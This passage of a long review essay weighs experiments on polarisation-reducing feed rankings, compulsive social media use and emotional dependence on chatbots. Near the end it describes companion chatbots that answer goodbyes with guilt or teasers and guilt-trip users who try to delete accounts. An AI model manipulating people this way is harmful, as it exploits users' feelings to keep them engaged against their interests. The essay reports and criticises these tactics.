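Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. The pre-election survey drew 5,700 responses and the January survey 3,739, while the original plan had allowed for as many as 12,000. Drop-out rates were similar across groups, so the comparison between feeds is probably fair. But the results describe people willing to keep a research extension for months, and someone who hated the new feed could have removed the extension and skipped the last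 survey.

Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X, or about 7%, 11% and 11% of average use in the browser. These figures are supposed to cover all five feeds, but they almost exactly match those for the two bridging-language feeds alone. This is probably because those two feeds started in September and the other three in October, so the statistical model may have had no suitable control days for the later ones. A plain average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The direction is the same on each platform, but the increase on X is much smaller, and the diverse-approval feed clearly reduced time there.

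### Whether the effects are small

A drop of 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the gap that participants started with. It would undo two and a half years of growth in American affective polarisation, at the average rate of 0.6 degrees a year, but that comparison makes the drop look larger than it is, because the growth has gone on for more than four decades.

Participants also had little exposure to the re-ranked feeds. They spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, although about half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Most of what they saw probably came through their phones, where the platforms' own ranking still applied. Re-ranking their feeds on every device might have a larger effect, but nobody knows how much larger. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants spent about 44 minutes a day on X, and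 the effect was only slightly bigger.

If a platform changed everyone's feed, the effects could spread further. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post from the Challenge's team, argues that less polarised people would share less polarising material, and that journalists and politicians might adapt to the new ranking. Both seem likely to some extent. But writers also respond to incentives in ways designers don't intend. If compassionate language made posts rank higher, propagandists would learn to write compassionately, and a classifier that had worked in an experiment could stop working once people had a reason to fool it.

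Other methods of reducing partisan hostility have produced bigger changes, averaging 5.4 degrees in a review cited by Stray and colleagues. But most of those were one-off exercises, and it is doubtful that their effects last or that anyone could repeat them across a whole country. A feed can keep working every day without people having to take part in anything. Its measured effects on each reader are small, but they would be worth having on a platform with many millions of users if they hold up and do little harm to users' experience.

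### Agreement and accuracy

Common ground is a poor goal for questions that have a right answer. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, give the example of whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. A feed that brought everyone to the same wrong belief about this would do harm.

An experiment by a University of Copenhagen researcher and his colleagues, published in a newer version in 2026, compared feeds built for agreement with feeds built for accuracy. 500 Americans, half recruited as liberals and half as conservatives, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their opinion on each topic, read three posts about it and gave their opinion again. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts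 that the researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

Each person got one of five rankings. One was random, and one showed the posts with the most votes of any kind. A personalised engagement feed showed the posts that the person's own side had upvoted most. The bridging feed showed the posts whose upvotes were split most evenly between liberals and conservatives. The "intelligence-based" feed was meant to show what Burton and colleagues call "inconvenient facts". It showed liberals posts that conservatives had upvoted and that other liberals had neither upvoted nor downvoted, and it did the reverse for conservatives.

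*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) found that the personalised engagement feed led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of the five feeds tested. People still tended to find highly engaging posts interesting and insightful. The bridging feed increased agreement on some topics and the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy on some, but neither was best on every topic.

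This was a fairly weak test of both ideas. Ranking by how evenly upvotes are split ignores how many there are, so a post with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 90 from liberals and 80 from conservatives. Either score in the earlier table would put the second post first. Two of the three forecasts turned out to be false, so a feed that only made people doubt predictions would have looked accurate on most of them. People answered straight after reading three posts, so the results show how a feed can move an opinion but not whether the change lasts until the next day.

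### Feeds ranked by values users choose

A platform could also let users choose what their feed prioritises. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set how much weight their feed gives to each of 19 basic values, the same kind of values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. A language model labels the values in each post, and the system ranks posts by combining these labels with the user's weights. A user could, for example, give more weight to caring and less to dominance.

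In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers reranked participants' own X feeds and asked them to identify the version based on their values. Participants could do so, though it was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06. If X ranked one post above another, the new feed had about a 53% chance of doing the same.

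People's ability to recognise a feed doesn't show that they would be better off with it, and these experiments didn't test whether they would keep using such a feed or become less hostile. It might not reduce hostility, since the feed Milli and colleagues built from users' stated wishes mainly removed posts by those users' political opponents.

### Who decides what counts as good content

All of these feeds depend on somebody's idea of a good post, and it is fair to ask what right researchers or companies have to impose theirs. A common reply is that engagement ranking involves such choices too. *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from the Ash Center, argues that platforms already reward divisive behaviour with attention. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present system is neutral, but it doesn't make any particular replacement legitimate.

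Ranking posts in these ways takes a lot of judgement. The stereotype feed in the Challenge didn't add posts that a language model rated as too pessimistic or too strongly partisan. That rule could exclude an accurate warning that a dam is about to fail, or posts by reformers, many of whom have been strongly partisan. One of the eight features that Piccardi and colleagues looked for was biased evaluation of politicised facts, which a model can't detect without some standard for an unbiased evaluation. Requiring four of the eight features makes a single misjudgement less important. The effect on people's feelings also didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, though that doesn't prove that the model treated both sides' posts fairly.

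Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they kept every post in people's feeds because they were concerned about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the downranked posts. But people saw 91% fewer of them, so a politician whose posts were downranked could still object to losing most of their readers.

Bridging seems to avoid only part of the problem, because readers' reactions decide what rises but somebody still has to choose the groups. The diverse approval feed also replaced readers' reactions with a language model's guesses about the average Democrat and Republican, and its designers hadn't systematically validated those guesses. Bridging also favours what both sides already accept. If a newspaper proves that one party's candidate took bribes, the other party's supporters may be the only ones who like the story.

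Letting users set the values answers the charge of paternalism better, but it helps less with polarisation, where part of the harm falls on other people. Many users never change a default, and about three-quarters of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were using X's default feed, so whoever sets the default would still decide for most people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues don't claim to settle how platforms, communities and users should share control, and acknowledge the risk that a platform or a government could use their method to force values on people.

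Feeds meant to reduce polarisation raise another difficulty because their purpose is to change how people feel. Under the test for user tampering described earlier, a feed tampers if it hides an insult to stop readers becoming more partisan, but not if it does so because readers say they don't want to see it. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, but a platform's users wouldn't have. A platform could largely solve this problem by telling users what the ranking is for and letting them switch it off. Many might well leave it on, since the users Milli and colleagues surveyed wanted the political tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline less than those in the chronological one.

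## Compulsive use of social media feeds

Compulsive use is using a service more than one wishes to, from habit or weak self-control. Being able to switch a feed off doesn't help much if people mean to stop scrolling and then carry on. Heavy use isn't necessarily compulsive, since a person can spend three hours a day on a feed and be content with that. Someone who spends forty minutes but wishes it were ten is closer to compulsive use. Habitual use isn't always compulsive either, because somebody who checks the weather every morning without thinking may have no wish to stop. People can also enjoy every video they watch and still regret spending the evening that way.

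Clinical addiction is narrower than compulsive use, because it also involves serious harm to a person's life. Someone who loses twenty minutes of planned reading to a feed each day is using it compulsively, but she isn't clinically addicted. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds gaming disorder. Neither recognises an addiction to social media, as Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) note in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*.

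### The self-control test

Economists look for compulsive use by comparing what people do with what they would have chosen in advance. Suppose a man decides on Sunday that he wants to spend half an hour a day on Instagram, and by Friday he has averaged an hour. He may have changed his mind, so economists also ask whether he would give up money for a limit that held him to half an hour. If he expected to keep to his plan, he would have no reason to pay for something that only takes options away. Paying is also better evidence than saying in a survey that he wants to cut down, because saying so costs nothing. But the test misses people who don't realise they have a problem, because they won't pay for a limit either.

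Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, combine weak self-control with habit in one model. Each period's use adds to a stock of habit:

Next period's habit = ρ × (present habit + present use)

Here ρ (rho), which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of the stock that carries over into the next period. The larger the stock, the more people want to use the apps. Temptation, γ (gamma), is how much more valuable an hour on the apps seems at the time than it did in advance. People have no self-control problem if γ is zero, but if it is positive they use the apps more than they would have chosen beforehand. Those who foresee the temptation will pay for a limit, and those who don't will underestimate their future use.

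Habit amplifies the effect of temptation. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes of use a day, and each lasting extra minute builds enough habit to add another half-minute. The first 20 minutes lead to another 10, those 10 lead to another 5, and so on, for a total of 40 extra minutes a day.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. The results aren't only about social media feeds, because they include browser use.

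A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. This lasting reduction is the evidence for habit, since a purely financial effect would have ended with the payments.

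The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a feature for setting their own daily limits, with no reward for using it. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% of this group still had limits strict enough to restrict their use at the end. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on their phones. People without the limits or the bonus underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

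From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Those 48 minutes are more than twice the drop that the limits produced, because the model adds the long-run effect of a weaker habit. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as the habit faded, but it shrank slightly. Declining motivation may have hidden the growth. Most people could extend their limits, usually after a short delay, so the limits probably didn't remove the whole self-control problem. The 16% figure is more certain than the 31% estimate, which is plausible but depends on the model.

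Participants also vary widely around the average. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The brief still relies on the 2020 data, although short videos have since become much more popular. It also cites a 2025 paper, but that paper is about how people feel when they use social media less, and its data are also from 2020. Five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved an index of well-being by about 0.05 SD. The bonus for using the apps less improved well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

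Limits may also have less effect outside an experiment, because the researchers guided participants through setting them and the limits built into most phones are easy to ignore. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but Allcott and colleagues warn that people may abandon a tool that is too strict. A delay of a few minutes before someone can extend a limit might be a good compromise if the temptation passes quickly. The 2020 experiment randomly varied this delay, but the researchers had not published the comparison when the brief came out.

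Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. On these figures, the benefits of social media well exceed the cost of overuse, but researchers usually estimate such benefits by asking how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

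### Platforms that users wish didn't exist

In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students that question, and then asked what it would be worth to them if other students left too (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The students knew the researchers might carry out their choices.

| Deactivating for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
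| Alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| When the researchers have asked other participating students to leave too | want $39 | want $37 |
| Together with all participating students at their university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

These are averages, and 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Suppose a student's answers match the TikTok averages. She would be $24 better off if nobody on campus used TikTok, but $55 worse off if she alone quit, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It undermines the inference from behaviour to preference, because she uses TikTok every day but would prefer that nobody on campus did.

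A trap doesn't require compulsion. A student with perfect self-control would make the same choice, and a time limit wouldn't help her, because her friends would still be on the platform. According to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished didn't exist. It was mentioned by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Some also mentioned addiction, so a person can have both problems.

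Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps to check whether the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone use. On average, students wanted to be paid before they would let everyone lose access to map apps.

A bigger weakness is that many users refused to join the deactivation study. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The dollar figures may not apply to students in general, let alone older users, but the trap seems to be common among students.

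### Which design features keep people scrolling

Critics usually blame compulsive use on particular features of an app. Testing this requires an experiment that changes one feature alone. Even if use changes, the feature may not be at fault, because people also use a service more when it gets better. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive only if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it. Autoplay and personalised ranking have the best experimental evidence of an effect on use, but there is much less evidence on whether people would choose to be without them.

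Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, which removes the natural stopping point at the end of a page. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), a small experiment, people who had to react to posts as they scrolled later recognised more of them than people who could scroll freely, but they had also spent longer on the posts. The experiment measured memory, so it doesn't show that infinite scroll makes people stay longer than they want to. Another small study, *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), removed Facebook's newsfeed. The average visit fell from 72 to 56 seconds, with no significant drop in total time. Because this removed the posts as well as the scrolling, the study can't isolate the effect of infinite scroll.

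Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 38 of 76 American Netflix users turned it off for 10 to 17 days. Compared with the control group, they watched 21 minutes less a day and their sessions were about 18 minutes shorter. The effect is surprisingly large given that people had been watching about 50 minutes a day, and in such a small study a few heavy viewers could account for much of it. Netflix also shows mostly long programmes, so the effect may differ in size on a feed of short videos.

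About half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One didn't want to get out of a comfortable position to find the remote. Judged by what users would choose in advance, autoplay seems to be a convenience for some people and a trap for others, though some of those who switched it back on just wanted things as they had been. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. Autoplay and recommendations were the main features that made people feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control.

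*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes the theory that people learn to associate notifications with a reward, until they open the app automatically when they see one. This habit is a plausible explanation, but the theory doesn't show how much compulsive use notifications cause.

The case that variable rewards drive compulsive use is also mostly theoretical. Variable rewards come unpredictably, as on a slot machine. A feed offers something similar when a very funny post turns up after an unknown number of dull ones, but so does any list of posts that differ in quality, including a reverse-chronological feed. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give two groups equally good posts, spacing the best ones evenly for one group and unpredictably for the other.

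Personalised ranking clearly increases use. Guess and colleagues found that people used Facebook less when given chronological feeds instead. Small improvements in ranking also increase use. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a field experiment on Netflix in which about two months' worth of improvements to recommendations raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%.

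It is less clear how much of this extra use is unwanted. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analysed 34,000 smartphone screenshots and found that the time people spent viewing recommended posts helped predict their regret. So did the length of the session, what they had meant to do when they opened the app, and the time they spent on comments and on accounts they subscribed to. Which app they used made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for these factors. The study can't show that recommended posts caused the regret, because the researchers didn't assign people to see them.

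### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Calling all this addiction can make an illness of ordinary pleasure. *Beyond time spent online* points out that researchers were already discussing "TV addiction" as a disorder in 1991. The evidence from Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues gives the objection some support. Questionnaires on social media addiction often add up six signs borrowed from research on other addictions:

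- salience, or thinking about social media a lot
- tolerance, or wanting more and more of it
- using it to change one's mood
- relapse after trying to cut down
- withdrawal, or feeling bad without it
- conflict with other people, work or school

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues gave two such questionnaires to 2,761 pupils in Spain, with an average age of nearly 15. Salience and tolerance formed a separate group from the other four signs. Pupils who scored higher on the other four tended to be more depressed, anxious and lonely, while higher scores for salience and tolerance went with less of all three. The survey can't show causes, but it suggests that a total score for all six signs would class some keen, contented users as addicts.

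This objection makes one of the more alarming figures from the 2020 experiment less informative. Allcott and colleagues found that 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of moderate addiction, but they counted salience and tolerance among those signs. The objection doesn't affect the results of the bonus and the limits, which measure what people did. The self-control test doesn't treat pleasure as a symptom either. In the same experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and setting a limit was optional.

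Economists use "addiction" to mean only habit combined with weak self-control, which also covers someone who regularly eats more crisps than she planned to. Most readers will take the word to mean something closer to alcoholism. Jurors might too, including those who found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 in a case about addictive design (see the section on responsibility). "Compulsive use" fits the evidence better for most people in these studies, although a few may have a problem as serious as "addiction" suggests.

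### A streak on a language-learning app

Suppose a woman is learning Portuguese with an app that counts how many days in a row she has studied. At ten to midnight on day 200, she wants to go to sleep, but she does a lesson to save her streak, which gives the company another day of engagement.

Her use probably isn't compulsive by the self-control test. She may have picked the app because she knew she would skip lessons without a push. If so, the streak works like a time limit, except that it holds her to more use instead of less. She also benefits from habit, because each week of study makes the next one easier.

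The streak could become a problem without any change to the app. A year later, she may speak Portuguese as well as she needs to and want to stop, but be unable to face losing a streak of 565 days. Or she may still want to learn, but repeat the easiest lesson every night because it counts as much as a hard one. In that case, the time she spent would match her plan, and the test would miss the problem unless somebody asked what she had meant to do with that time.

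A streak, like a collective trap, works partly by making it worse to stay away rather than by making the lessons better. Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings support regulating features that mainly penalise people for not using a product. But a learner may want that penalty, just as other people pay for a limit. The app could find out by asking her every month whether she wants to keep the streak, at a time of day when it isn't about to end, and by letting her pause it without losing her count. If she keeps it running on those terms, doing a lesson at ten to midnight to save it is part of her plan.

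## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Chatbots can keep people coming back by offering them company. Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot: they feel a need for its company or support and are distressed when it is unavailable. As with compulsive use, hours of use don't determine whether someone is dependent. A person who turns to a chatbot only twice a month may be dependent on it if they panic during an outage. Randomised trials suggest that the way a chatbot behaves towards people can, within a few weeks, make them sadder to lose it. The trials have found no clear effect on loneliness, but none lasted more than a month.

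### Attachment, comfort and reliance for tasks

As Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, psychologists define attachment more strictly than the everyday sense of being fond of something. A person with an attachment bond wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, explores the world more confidently because of them, and suffers when separated from them. A small child usually has such a bond with a parent. Taking comfort from a chatbot after a bad day shows only one of these four features.

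Loneliness is also different from emotional dependence. It is the feeling of having too little closeness, however much company a person has. It may lead someone to use a chatbot, result from using one, or be unrelated to chatbot use. Someone who relies on a chatbot for tasks such as writing emails may also be upset during an outage, but she misses the practical help rather than an emotional connection.

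Dolan reports on a 2026 review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who checked 12 studies of social robots and chatbots against these stricter definitions. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The review is better evidence about the studies than about the users. One of the 12 studies surveyed a group of students using Replika, a companion app, and found that 90% felt at least moderately supported by it, but the survey couldn't show whether any of them were attached to it in the strict sense. The review is also small and isn't presented as exhaustive. According to the HBS AI Institute, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that attachment theory does explain people's relationships with AI companions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot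 Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes addictions to roleplay, to artificial companions and to endless questions and answers. It is based on users' own accounts, which can show that some people struggle to stop but not how many.

Questionnaires measure emotional dependence by asking people how much they need the chatbot and how they feel without it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of these scales may mix emotional dependence with reliance for tasks. People also mix the two when they call themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 called themselves dependent, although they didn't score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly seem to have meant that they used chatbots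 constantly and handed work over to them. When asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, they gave a median answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish relying on a chatbot for emotional support, which may be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens a person's autonomy. They studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI. In 63.2% of the conversations, the user showed at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, and 10.5% contained signs of harm.

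The 63.2% figure depends heavily on how long the conversations were. Such behaviour appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, but if those messages were spread randomly, a conversation with ten messages from the user would contain at least one of them 64% of the time. People who donate their chats to researchers also may not be typical users.

### How common dependence is

Surveys of how many people use chatbots for company or support give very different answers:

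| Group | What they had used chatbots for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| British adults | The same, every day | 4% |
| American adults | Personal matters, including relationship advice | 27% |
| American adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| American adults | Companionship | 4% |
| American teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

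The British figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The 27% comes from a poll cited in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), and the other American figures come from surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues. Much of the difference between the figures is probably due to how the questions were worded. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to apologise to a sister would count towards the 27% but not towards the 4% who use chatbots for companionship.

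None of these surveys measured dependence. Even the 4% of British adults who use chatbots this way every day may include many who would hardly miss them. Company figures are even less informative. Replika claims more than 42 million users, according to Singapore Management University, but that doesn't show how many still use it or depend on it. Counting the users of companion apps also misses most people who seek company or support from AI. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% of those who had done so used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, while only 5% used a product designed for companionship.

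### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

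The paper's current abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had. In the data from the paper's first version, heavier users were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier, sees fewer of their shared friends and talks to the chatbot for twenty minutes a night. Heavy use would seem to have harmed him even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for events during the month.

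The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, instead reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that these advantages faded with heavy use. Those results came from comparing people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time, which can mislead when the type of chatbot people are assigned affects how long they talk. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice, so someone who spent six minutes a day on text was an unusually keen user, while the same time was about average for the expressive voice. If lonely people tend to talk for longer, text would look worse in this comparison even if it had the same effect as voice.

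The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so its finding of no effect applies only to differences between ways of using a chatbot. The trial can't show how any of them compares with not using one.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to shift it towards a chosen style. They controlled the strength of the shift by multiplying the vector by a number, λ (lambda). At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual.

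The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with people who used relationship-avoiding models (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +7.4 points out of 100 |
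| How helpful they found it | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 SD |
| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

In the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warmer models had fallen and ratings of the colder ones had risen. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, slightly faster with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they like less and less.

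The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence for dependence is weaker than it sounds. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, and people can be sorry to lose something without needing it. The researchers report that 23% of participants became sadder to stop while liking the model less, and call this a sign of dependency forming. But 68% became sadder to stop and 41% came to like the model less, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both, more than the 23% who did. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one, about one more showed this combination.

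At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This measures behaviour rather than self-reported feelings, but many people are polite to machines, so the researchers ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people talked to a model only once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after a single conversation. A single conversation with a warmer model had no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI company a month later. Both results suggest that repetition matters, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

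Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked at around λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about λ = 0.28, and that models were getting warmer each year. A company can end up with dependent users without intending to, because if it keeps whichever version people like best in short tests, it will move towards the level of warmth that also produces the most attachment.

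A month of talking to a model had no measurable effect on people's health, good or bad. The margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 SD, so a sizeable average effect in either direction is unlikely. The topic mattered slightly more than the model's warmth. People who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had talked to a model only once, so the difference may reflect a benefit of the political conversations rather than harm from the personal ones.

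### Short relief and long-term loneliness

The case for chatbot companions rests mainly on short-term relief. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, reports that in short experiments a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Moen writes for an app maker, but the article also reports that heavier use over months is associated with more loneliness. Even temporary relief can be worth having, for example for someone who can't sleep at three in the morning and may have no one else to talk to.

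However, trials lasting weeks have found little sign that this relief builds up over time. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes one by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a very supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. This is a demanding comparison for the chatbot because a fellow student can become a friend, but that is also a good reason to prefer a fellow student to a chatbot.

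*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Only 155 people finished, so the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.45 SD. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end. These reports don't suggest that Replika reduced people's interest in others or satisfied their wish for company.

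People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. Their scores on a separate measure of social health didn't change accordingly, so they may have overestimated the benefit.

There are no such trials over longer periods, only surveys. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and its two measures of loneliness gave different results. On a single question about emotional isolation, people became lonelier after increasing their use of social chatbots. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

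Both results could be right if chatbots affect a passing feeling of isolation more than they affect a person's friendships. A bad day can also distort the answer to a single question more easily, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Following people over time shows which change came first, but something else, such as a move to a new city, could still cause both changes. The study gives reason to worry about long-term use, but it is not strong evidence that such use makes people lonely.

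### How one good conversation leads to another

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that the bigger danger lies in how chatbots change people's later choices. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People often come across emotional support by accident, for example while asking for help with a tense email.
2. The support is better than they expected, so they think more highly of chatbots as confidants.
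3. Next time they go to the chatbot first, because it is always available and won't judge them.
4. They confide in other people less, so those relationships weaken and become harder to return to.

Path dependence means that early choices shape later ones. Suppose a woman expects a chatbot to help with three in ten of her troubles and her brother to help with six. One night he is asleep, so she tries the chatbot. She finds that it helps with seven in ten and asks it first from then on. Her brother might have helped with eight in ten once he knew her troubles better, but she never finds out.

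The main evidence comes from the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The changes were negligible among those assigned impersonal topics. Since the researchers assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused the shift.

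This supports the second step and perhaps the third, but not the fourth. People may not act on a stated preference, and the assigned topics had no significant effect on how much they socialised. The shift might also be sensible, since someone who discovers that a chatbot is good at talking through a quarrel may keep her friends for everything else. A month may be too short for friendships to weaken, so the argument remains plausible, but its most important part hasn't been tested.

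Shi and colleagues also blame features that companies add, including memory, and want regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers from emotional conversations. Kirk and colleagues gave a random half of their participants a model with memory. These participants noticed the memory and saw the model as slightly more of a friend, but memory had almost no effect on how engaging they found the model or on their health. Limiting memory might therefore achieve less than making the chatbot's manner more neutral.

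Tactics that discourage people from leaving are harder to defend. De Freitas has studied manipulative farewells, in which a companion chatbot responds to a goodbye with guilt or a teaser to keep the user talking. Neuroscience News mentions "guilt-tripping" messages shown to people who try to delete their accounts. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that seem to need the user to check on them every day. Such tactics can increase engagement without improving the companionship, and they work best on users who think of the chatbot as having feelings.

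### Grief after an update

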